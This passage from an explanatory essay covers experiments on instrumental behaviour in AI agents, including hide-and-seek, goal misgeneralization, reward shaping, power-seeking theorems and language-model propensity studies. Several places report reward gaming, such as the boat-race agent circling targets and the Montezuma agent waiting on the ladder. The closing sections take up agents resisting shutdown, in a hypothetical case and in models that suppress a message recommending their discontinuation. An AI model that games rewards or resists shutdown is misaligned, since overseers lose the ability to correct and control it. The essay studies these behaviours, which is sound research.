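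So the objection is right that the designers supplied the tools and, for the forts and ramps, their purpose. Most people who looked at the arena and read the rules would think of barricading a door, and probably of using a ramp to climb over the barricade. The objection is less convincing if it means that the agents had nothing left to find. Starting from random movements, they had to learn how to steer a box, which gaps to close and how to finish in time, and their opponents created the need for each new strategy. The objection fails for box surfing, since nobody had put boxes there for agents to ride.

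Baker and colleagues accept a version of the objection. They describe the game's space of strategies as bounded and think the agents would be unlikely to go beyond the six they found. This limits the experiment's value as evidence about instrumental convergence. It is good evidence that competition can lead agents to use objects in ways the reward doesn't specify, but much weaker evidence that agents would look for resources in an environment that nobody had stocked with them.

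Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not part of the project, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work imitates evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Strategies that emerge over hundreds of millions of games in one kind of arena look more like evolution, and the agents had only mixed success when OpenAI tested whether their skills transferred to other tasks.

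### Later versions of the experiment

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, reproduced the first four stages in a smaller arena with one room, one box and one ramp. Ordinary self-play produced all four, using essentially the same learning algorithm as OpenAI's. Their own method needed half as much experience as self-play. It restarts games from positions the agents have already visited, and favours those where the agents' estimates of who is winning are changing quickly or disagree. For example, while the hiders were learning to build forts, many games began with the hiders already inside the room. The replication suggests that the early stages were not an accident of one training run, although it is not fully independent because Yi Wu is an author of both papers.

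Chen and colleagues chose this arena partly because its equilibrium is known. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The rules fix the equilibrium before training starts, but that doesn't prove that the design already contained the solution. The rules of chess also fix the best way to play, and nobody credits the game's inventors with every opening that players have found since. It matters more that people could work out the answer for the small arena in advance, whereas OpenAI's team did not foresee surfing in the large one.

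Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) changed both the environment and the rewards in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They left out ramps because their agents could fly, and their abstract reported only chasing and fort-building as replicated strategies. They also rewarded hiders for closing a door or window. Blocking an entrance therefore earned points directly, so these forts are not evidence that agents find fort-building on their own. The paper compares its 2.3 million steps to shelter-building with 25 million for OpenAI, but the OpenAI figure counts whole games of 240 steps each, which comes to 6 billion steps. Kamal and colleagues did see some familiar misbehaviour, such as seekers slipping through walls after high-speed collisions.

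In *AgentGarten* (2026), the players are pretrained models that see the arena through generated first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they review the games and write notes for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games). *AgentGarten* cautions against comparing these numbers directly with OpenAI's 25 million and 100 million games, because the new agents already know about objects and tools from pretraining, while OpenAI's 2019 agents could not have started with the idea of a fort. The new agents mainly had to learn how to carry out an idea. For example, one seeker moved the ramp closer to the wall after its jump fell short.

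None of these three papers reports box surfing, but repeating the full experiment now takes much less computing time. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett et al., 2023) describes a rebuilt hide-and-seek environment that can simulate more than 1.9 million steps a second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 458 million games of 240 steps would take about 16 hours, not counting training the networks. A rebuilt simulator might not allow surfing, though, because programmers who deliberately copy the boxes, ramps and locks may remove an incidental affordance without knowing it was there.

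## What does changing the environment show?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek team trained new agents in several altered arenas, and these agents often found another way to win. The team also gave new tasks to its already trained agents, which made surprisingly little use of what they had learned about boxes and ramps.

### Hide-and-seek in altered arenas

In the main experiment, the number of agents, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls varied from game to game. An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports how many of the six stages new agents reached when the researchers reduced this variation.

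| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
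| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that variation helps new strategies to emerge, but their results fit a narrower conclusion at least as well, that walls help. As long as there were walls, the agents reached all six stages, even with one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shape. The number of stages fell only when the researchers removed the walls, which made the games more alike but also made forts slower to build. A hider in a room can shut itself in by blocking a doorway or two, while a hider in the open has to surround itself with boxes. A lone hider also has no one to help. In the main arena, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during their head start than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Lone hiders without walls may have built no forts because they couldn't finish one in time.

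In two of the three settings with lone agents and no walls, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. They still used boxes to stay out of sight, but in a way that suited open ground.

The simpler "quadrant" environment removed the agents' ability to lock ramps, though they could still lock boxes. It had two boxes, a ramp and a single corner room with one or two doors. Both teams lost points for taking an object out of the arena, which discouraged the hiders from getting rid of the ramp that way. The hiders learned to drag the ramp into the room and then block the doors with the boxes. The paper illustrates one game in which one hider fetched the ramp while the other pulled a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

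Hiders in the main arena locked ramps or pushed them through walls, while those in the quadrant arena dragged them indoors. Training seems to have favoured keeping ramps from the seekers by whatever method the arena allowed.

The experiment does not show that an individual hider would switch methods, because the quadrant hiders had never been able to lock a ramp. If a hider from the main arena could no longer lock ramps, it might drag them indoors or keep trying to lock them for the rest of the game.

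*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. The agent has a library in which several tools do the same job. Partway through a task, the set of working tools changes without notice, and the test measures whether the agent switches tools or keeps calling the ones it is used to. The failed calls appear in the agent's record of the task, which gives it evidence of the change. A hide-and-seek version would disable ramp locking halfway through the hiders' head start.

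### Tools of different shapes

In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) varied the tool and kept the task the same. A simulated arm with a gripper had to bring an object down to the bottom of an arena. The object started out of reach, so the arm needed a tool, which was shaped like a T, an L or an I.

The T has a hook on both sides, and the agent typically hooked the object and dragged it down. It succeeded in 62% of attempts with the T, 50% with the L and 45% with the I. The I is a plain stick, which the object easily slips off. In 71% of its successes with the I, the agent reached well past the object and made a wide sweep, and in 11% it hit the object as if with a bat. When the hook of the L pointed away from the object, the agent sometimes used the L like a stick, mainly when the object was close, and sometimes moved it round to the other side so that the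 hook caught, mainly when the object was far away. The paper's text and its table disagree about which was more common.

The agent's technique therefore depended on the tool and on where the object was. But Nguyen and Choe trained each agent on all three tool shapes used in the test, so the results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar tool, or what an agent trained only on sticks would learn.

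The designers had also supplied the idea of using a tool, by giving the agent a little reward for moving its gripper towards the handle, more for grasping it and more again for touching the object with the far end. Picking up the tool was therefore not an instrumental strategy, although nothing in the reward favoured sweeping over hitting. The agent also threw the tool at the object in 11% of its successes with the I and never with the T. Throwing may be less inventive than it sounds, as Nguyen and Choe suggest that it may happen when the arm is about to lose its grip.

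### What the trained hiders could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues also put trained agents, with their policies frozen, into arenas with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. The hiders had trained in teams of one to three, with two ramps. Their reward fell only gradually in teams of four to six, or with three or four ramps. Extra boxes made very little difference.

Agents that had memorised a fixed series of movements would have done much worse. But the test changed only the number of objects, and every ramp was still a threat, so it cannot distinguish hiders that lock ramps out of habit from hiders that lock them to remove a threat. A hider that locks every ramp it sees, whether or not the ramp is a threat, would also cope with a third one.

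The team then tested the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, comparing them with untrained agents and with the agents it had rewarded for novelty.

| Task | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for novelty |
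| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as the untrained agents, but slightly slower to reach it |

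In the Shelter Construction task, agents that had built forts over hundreds of millions of games learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents that had no prior experience with boxes.

The researchers also compared agents from each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, which requires memory and navigation, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as later ones. So skill at building probably wasn't what helped with Construction From Blueprint.

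Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled with the rest of what the agents had learned. The setup of the new tasks may have added to the difficulty. In hide-and-seek, each agent could see a countdown of the hiders' head start, and the hiders did their building during that countdown. In the new tasks the countdown always read zero, which in hide-and-seek meant that the time for building was over.

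In every task except Object Counting, the researchers reset the last layer of each network and trained the agents further instead of testing a frozen policy, so the scores partly measure how easily a network learns something new. Still, if the hiders had learned a general way to close off a space with boxes, it should have given them some advantage in closing off a cylinder.

### When keys become the goal

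In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When it was tested without further training in mazes with surplus keys, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it also tried to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which it was already carrying, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests stayed closed.

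An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have no reason to chase a picture of a key it already had. This agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although collecting them had started as a way to open chests. Anyone who had watched only the training mazes could have called key collecting an instrumental strategy, and on the weak reading of the term they would have been right, because training favoured keys only for the chests they opened. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they gave it more frequent feedback than opened chests did, and the two went together in training.

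A single test of a frozen policy can leave several explanations open. In the same paper, a CoinRun agent kept running to the far right when the coin was elsewhere. It might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall at the end. To distinguish between these, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

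*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* extends the key-and-chest experiment by training new agents on a mixture of mazes, most with scarce keys and the rest with surplus keys. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys. In another maze task, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually on a dish, and moving the cheese away from the dish in about 1% of training levels was enough to prevent a similar error.

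The paper also proves why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that wastes its time in all of those mazes but performs perfectly in the rest falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that still collects keys for their own sake. If one maze in a thousand has surplus keys, for example, this behavior lowers the average return by at most 0.001.

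### Is the strategy useless, or only hard to find?

The main confound in retraining tests is that removing an object can make a strategy harder to find, even if the strategy would still earn reward. When a behaviour disappears after the removal, researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had been responding to an incentive that is now gone.

Suppose that hiders moving at random manage to block a doorway with a box in one game in a million. The researchers then widen the doorway so that blocking it takes two boxes. If placing each box is an independent piece of luck, random play now succeeds in one game in a trillion. Over 100 million games, hiders would block the narrow doorway by chance about 100 times, but they would almost certainly never block the wide one. A blocked doorway is worth the same in both arenas. (Real training is less hopeless than this, because agents improve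 as they go and a half-blocked doorway may hide them some of the time.)

Several hide-and-seek results show the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues call tool use a hard exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the amount of experience the agents needed, even though a fort would have been just as useful.

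In another version, hiders also earned rewards for eating food that kept reappearing at random within a central square, so they did best with a fort around the whole square. Such forts emerged after 15 billion samples of experience when the side of the square was a sixth of the arena's, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This could be because a fort around the larger square took too long to build to be worth it, or because it was worth it but the agents never discovered how to build one.

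An automated version of this mistake occurred in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. One training method searched for mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score and trained the agent on them. When a program calculated the best possible score exactly, the method worked well even if surplus-key mazes were very rare. When the method used the best score any agent had achieved so far in each maze, it did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely scored well in surplus-key mazes by chance, so the best recorded score was low and there seemed to be little room for improvement.

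Experience can also make a strategy easier to find while the incentive stays the same. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, hung a toy banana out of reach and put a small box elsewhere in the chamber. All eleven pigeons had learned to peck the banana for food. Five had also learned, in separate lessons, to push the box towards a green spot and to climb onto a fixed box under the banana. All five pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it, three within about two minutes. Two birds that had not learned to climb failed, and so did two that had not learned to push. Two more had learned to push the box but not towards anything, and one of them reached the banana after more than 14 minutes of apparently aimless pushing. The trainers had taught every part of the solution but had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana, so the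 combination was new.

An animal can combine skills in a new way without planning to. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later replication in which two pigeons learned to push the box away from the spot. In the test, one pushed the box away from the banana and the other didn't push it at all. This suggests that the pigeons treated the banana as they had learned to treat the spot, whether or not doing so got them closer to food.

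### Controls

The simplest control is to train for longer. If the behaviour appears after ten times as many games, it was only hard to find. If it still doesn't appear, the result remains ambiguous, because the behaviour may need far more games than that. In the example above, the hiders would need a million times as many games with the wide doorway to get the same number of lucky successes.

Researchers can measure the incentive directly instead of waiting for agents to find the strategy by chance. One way is to write a program that carries out the strategy in the changed environment and compare its score with the new agents' scores. Another is to put agents that already build forts in the new arena and continue training them. If they keep building and outscore newly trained agents, forts still raise scores there and the new agents had failed to discover them. If they stop building and their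 scores rise, the incentive has gone. Pretrained models, such as the players in *AgentGarten*, allow a similar comparison because their pretraining already covers the idea of a fort. If such players built forts in an arena where untrained agents never did, under the same rules and reward, the untrained agents would probably have failed to build them because the strategy was hard to discover.

Another approach is to leave an object in place and remove only its use. In *"Insight" in pigeons*, Cook and Fowler (2013) did this by adding a second box to the box-and-banana problem. It was the same size and colour as the first, but had a funnel and blunt spikes on top so that a pigeon could not stand on it. The pigeons had learned to push both boxes equally well. If the pigeons understood what the box was for, they should have pushed only the flat one to the banana.

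The birds pushed both boxes. In its first test, one bird moved the useless spiked box 138 cm and the useful box 108 cm. Another reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, but took between 57 and 262 seconds, compared with 24 seconds when it had only the useful box. In one of those tests it moved the spiked box much further than the useful one. It could tell the boxes apart, because when only the spiked box earned food, it learned within a session to push only that one. The sample was very small, and a third bird hardly touched either box. The birds had also practised standing only on other boxes, so they had to judge from its shape alone that the spiked box was useless. The original problem did not require that judgement, though a person would find it easy.

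In hide-and-seek, the equivalent would be a ramp too low to get a seeker over a wall. Hiders would need to train with both low and normal ramps to learn the difference. The researchers would then freeze the policy and raise all the walls in some arenas, so that the normal ramps were useless too. Hiders that locked ramps out of habit would still lock the normal ones, while those that responded to what a ramp could do would leave them alone. The second prediction assumes that the hiders could see how high the walls were and had trained with walls of different heights.

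The researchers would also need to know how often the hiders would lock a useless ramp by accident. In the shield experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, even the agents that had learned to stop seeking shields picked some up after the monsters were gone, but at roughly the same rate as an agent moving at random. Those pickups were therefore not evidence that the agents were still seeking shields.

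## What does changing the reward show?

In a reward ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the reward and leave the environment unchanged. They then train new agents, because a frozen policy would behave the same way under the new reward. The results can show which parts of the reward were needed to produce a behaviour, and whether the designers had in effect rewarded the behaviour itself.

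### Four ways to change the reward

In the earlier button example, pressing the button earns a bonus of 0.06 and prevents an interruption that would otherwise occur half the time. Researchers could turn the bonus and the goal reward on or off separately and train new agents under each combination.

| Reward for the goal | Bonus | Value of pressing | Value of walking straight | What competent new agents do |
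|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.591 | 0.295 | Press |
| 1 | None | 0.531 | 0.295 | Press |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | Press |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | Either |

Either reward alone is enough to produce the pressing. A researcher who removed only the bonus might call the pressing instrumental, while one who removed only the reward for the goal might say the designers had rewarded the pressing directly. The original agent had both rewards, so neither experiment shows why it pressed.

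Four kinds of change are common, and they exclude different explanations.

- Removing a shaping reward tests direct reward, as described earlier. If new agents stop pressing, the bonus may have been their only reason to press, or it may just have helped them find the button.
- Setting the final reward to zero tests whether the behaviour needs a goal at all. If agents stop pressing, the remaining bonuses and the convenient position of the button cannot explain it by themselves. If no reward is left, the agents learn nothing, and their rate of pressing shows how often it happens by chance.
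- Replacing the objective tests whether the behaviour depends on one particular goal. Agents sent to other places beyond the interruption should still press. Agents sent somewhere on the near side should not, and if they do, the environment is probably drawing the behaviour out of any agent that trains there.
- Training many agents, each with its own random reward, tests whether the designers happened to choose an unusually favourable reward. It does not test whether they chose an unusually favourable layout.

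### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some shaping rewards cannot make a useless behaviour worthwhile. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let designers give every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent takes action *a* and moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. Whatever potentials the designers choose, the policies that were best before are still best afterwards. This is because the extra rewards cancel over an episode:

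[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. This holds if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, or goes on forever with γ below 1.

The button environment's designers could replace their bonus with a potential of 0.1 for every state in which the agent has already pressed the button, and 0 for all others, including the end of the episode. With γ at 0.9, pressing would add 0.09 to the reward. Each of the next four steps would subtract 0.01, and the step into the goal would subtract 0.1. After discounting, these changes add up to zero. Without the risk of interruption, the best policy under this potential would be to walk past the button, but under the simple bonus of 0.06 it would still be to press it.

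Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that do not have this form. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two failures of shaping. An agent steering a simulated bicycle earned rewards for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it without arriving. An agent in a boat race earned rewards for hitting targets along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same ones repeatedly. With a potential based on distance, the bicycle agent would have lost reward for every metre it moved away from its destination.

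Shaping rewards without the guarantee can directly supply a strategy, as when Kamal and colleagues rewarded hiders for closing doors. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on these simpler rewards. So when a trained robot does something clever with an object, it is worth checking whether its reward included a term for that object.

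Potential-based shaping rules out direct reward as the reason a policy is best, but designers can still use it to make that policy easy to find. If they set each state's potential to the highest return available from that state, the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward, and an agent that looks one step ahead will find it. An agent without shaping might need millions of attempts to reach the same policy.

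### A small reward for the means can replace the end

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when a reward slightly confuses means with ends. Their example has three states.

- The common state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, ε.
- The instrumental goal comes next, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

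If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always moves on earns an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.97

per step. Now suppose the designers set the reward for the instrumental goal to +1 instead of −1, to encourage the agent to get there. This is only 1% of the reward for the terminal goal. But an agent that stays at the instrumental goal now collects 1 on every step, while an agent that keeps moving on averages 0.99. The best policy under the new reward is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there forever. By the original reward this earns −1 per step, the worst average possible.

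Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small mistake of this kind can have the same effect. They consider rewards that mix each state's true reward with its value, the return expected to follow from it. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the effect occurs once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Two properties of the environment make slight confusion so harmful. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Others have a high value and the agent can visit them without limit, but their own reward is well below average.

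Designers can introduce the confusion by learning the reward from people's choices, even if they write no shaping reward. Someone comparing two short clips of an agent will tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A standard algorithm treats this preference as evidence that the position is itself rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons between single moves, the learned reward is identical to the value function except for a constant. They also cite a 2018 experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must get past a ladder to fetch a key. The agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

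The agent's waiting on the ladder shows that the climb was not just an instrumental strategy, because an agent that climbed only to get the key would have no reason to stay there. The climb alone would have been consistent with an instrumental strategy.

The same mechanism could make an agent appear to resist shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and the reward learned from their choices also gives it a small reward for each step towards shutting down. The agent may then earn the most by repeating those steps and never shutting down. An observer might think it was protecting itself so that it could pursue some other goal. Removing the reward for the steps would test this, since an agent with another goal would still have a reason to stay on.

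This shutdown case is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The *Montezuma's Revenge* result is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, although the designers could easily see the problem in that game.

### Hide-and-seek with other rewards

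In the original hide-and-seek game, rewards depended almost entirely on who could see whom. An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes what happened when the team added a reward for food, and when it removed the reward for hiding.

In one version, five food pellets lay close together in the middle of the arena. After the head start, the hiders could earn a point per step from each pellet if one of them was close enough to eat it and the whole team was hidden from the seekers. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. The amount they ate fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to keep the ramps away.

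The reward did not depend directly on the boxes, but the hiders put them in different places when the reward changed. If the hiders had pushed boxes together merely because boxes were available, the food should have made little difference. The result is consistent with training having reinforced fort-building because of what the forts protected.

Adding a reward is not always enough to change behavior. In the version with moving food, the hiders ignored the food when the feeding area was largest. A fort around that area needs walls 1.5 times as long as a fort around the smallest area, but the hiders had eight long boxes in each case.

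The food-protection game replaced the objective completely, so hiding no longer earned anything. Fifty pellets were scattered over a large central square. The seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost 3. The three hiders had seven long boxes, and they could prepare during the first 100 of the game's 200 steps, while the two seekers could not move. The hiders could not move for the last 60 steps.

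Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around as much food as possible, but the hiders never did. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of experience, they learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, a result the researchers call "completely surprising". Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

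This is some of the best evidence in the paper that agents can find uses for objects that the designers did not intend. The designers supplied the boxes, the long head start and the conflict over food, and they expected a particular structure. The reward favoured any way of keeping seekers from the food, and the agents learned an easier one. The designers kept the seekers still only to give the hiders time to build, but the simulator also let other agents push them, so the seekers were also movable objects, an incidental affordance.

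The team also varied a 1-point penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer wall. The penalty was meant to keep hiders near the food.

| When the penalty applied | Samples before the trap emerged | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the head start | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the trap closed |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

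The hiders learned the trap fastest without the penalty, so the penalty did not produce it. The penalty did change how they carried it out. In the last version, they used a box as a pole to push the seekers towards the wall without going near the wall themselves.

In a separate comparison, Baker and colleagues replaced the game's reward with one for reaching situations the agents had rarely encountered, and measured how far agents and boxes moved. The results depended heavily on what counted as a new situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted, a single agent moved around and pushed boxes consistently. When rotation and speed counted too, boxes moved much less. They also moved little in games with one to three agents when everything the agents could observe counted. A second way of rewarding novelty, designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better.

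Counting only box positions comes close to rewarding agents for moving boxes. The designers had in effect chosen which objects the agents should explore, and without this help the agents largely left the boxes alone, so forts probably don't appear simply because boxes are easy to push. But a novelty reward is also a poor test of what agents do without a goal, because it gives an agent little for rebuilding a fort it has already built many times.

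### Random rewards and two doors

The food games used only a few objectives, all chosen by the same team. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by considering every possible reward in a given environment and asking which actions are best under most of them.

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second leads to a choice of three others. Each outcome is permanent, all four are equally far away, and the agent maximizes long-run reward. If the rewards for the outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the second door is the right choice three times in four.

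If the designers put six outcomes behind the first door, it becomes the right choice six times in nine, or two times in three. This reverses the result without any change to the agent or the second door.

The theorems do not require independent rewards. Researchers can take any list of rewards and shuffle it among the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: being eaten by a ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them, and staying alive is best in four. In general, if one option contains *n* separate copies of another's possible outcomes, it is at least as good as the other under at least n/(n + 1) of the shuffles, the same share as in Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown.

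Turner and colleagues connect this to power, which they define as the average ability to achieve goals from a given state *s*:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest return available from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being there already, and E is an average over possible rewards. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state where it can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, which is why most rewards favour avoiding it.

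The discount rate matters too. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward for the next state. If the rewards just inside the two doors are random and independent, each door is then best half the time, no matter how many outcomes lie behind it. Designers usually choose the discount rate as well as the layout.

A researcher could turn this into an experiment by training 100 agents, each with its own random reward, in front of the original two doors. If about 75 chose the second door, that would not show that agents like to keep their options open, because an agent that ignored its reward and picked one of the four outcomes at random would also go through the second door three times in four. Turner and Tadepalli show that even agents that minimise their reward stay alive in two thirds of the Pac-Man shuffles. The share of agents choosing a door therefore reflects how many outcomes lie behind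 it, and is weak evidence of how they choose.

A better measure is whether each agent reaches the best outcome under its own reward. Competent agents would nearly always do so, while agents choosing at random would do so a quarter of the time. A high success rate would show that the agents were using the door to reach something beyond it, though the 75% would still be a result of the floor plan.

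### Can counting outcomes predict what agents will do?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks we can learn very little about real agents from the counting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there.

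Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two options, each of which creates a problem for them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could avoid the danger by building one. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as a single outcome, because counting one sheep is much like counting another. But then the number of states no longer matters, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relied on that number.

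Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her does not become more dangerous when blackmail and murder become options, even though most shuffles of that person's values now favour a crime. The shuffles would matter only if the person could easily have ended up with any of them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar point about designers, who choose rewards with some care. To predict what the designers' agents will do, researchers need to know which rewards the designers are likely to choose.

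The best reply is to shuffle rewards only among the things people might ask an agent to do, rather than among all states. Turner and Tadepalli offer a model for this, although they wrote before Thorstad's papers. They consider versions of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the reward depends only on the items the player is carrying at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can get a key, while one that explores further can also get a sword. If the agent stays because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values gives it a reason to leave.

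Adding a thousand empty corridors to the first room would not affect this argument, because none of them contains a sword. Similarly, the number of states in Dreamland matters little, because people rarely want an agent to count imaginary sheep. Most of the jobs they do want done require the agent to be running, so staying on is useful for most of those jobs.

This reply answers the Dreamland objection, but it loses much of the theorems' appeal. The conclusion now depends on which tasks people set and what agents learn from them, and Thorstad says these facts are missing. The reply also shows only that staying on is useful. Gallow's distinction implies that an agent might still have better reasons to let people switch it off, especially if its designers had rewarded it for doing so. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say that their warning does not apply to agents that share human interests.

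They also point out that an agent's behaviour can respond to a change in reward only if its training method can find the alternatives. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so swapping the values of the key and the sword would have made no difference. An experiment with random rewards and an algorithm that weak would show no tendency to explore, even in a layout where exploring was nearly always worthwhile.

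## How do prompts and pretraining complicate the question for language models?

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about machines that resist shutdown and papers predicting that machines would do so. Its prompt specifies what to achieve and sometimes includes hints about how. Outsiders usually can't see or change the rewards its developer used in training, so they can rarely run the retraining tests and reward ablations that work for game agents.

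Outsiders can still change the prompt and the files and tools available to the model. This is a frozen-policy test, but unlike a game agent, a language model gets its goal from the prompt, so researchers can remove the goal without retraining and see how the model's behavior changes. The drawback is that a single sentence can have several effects. Telling a model that it faces replacement changes its incentives, but may also evoke a familiar kind of story or reveal that the model is being tested.

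### Changing the prompt one piece at a time

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of the prompt and its surroundings independently. They wrote 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a formula for the odds of this behaviour:

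odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here b is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature F. Doubling the odds raises a 5% rate to about 10%, or a 33% rate to 50%.

Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaving would serve a goal. These included whether the model faced a threat and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six included the date and how independently the model should act. The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour, although a different choice of features could have given a different split.

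Four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what the humans wanted, telling the model to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. A threat to the model was not among them. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary by UK AISI, the government institute that ran the study, reports that a goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Models therefore respond to incentives in the direction that instrumental reasoning predicts, but they respond about as much to wording that doesn't change the incentives.

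### The shutdown experiments

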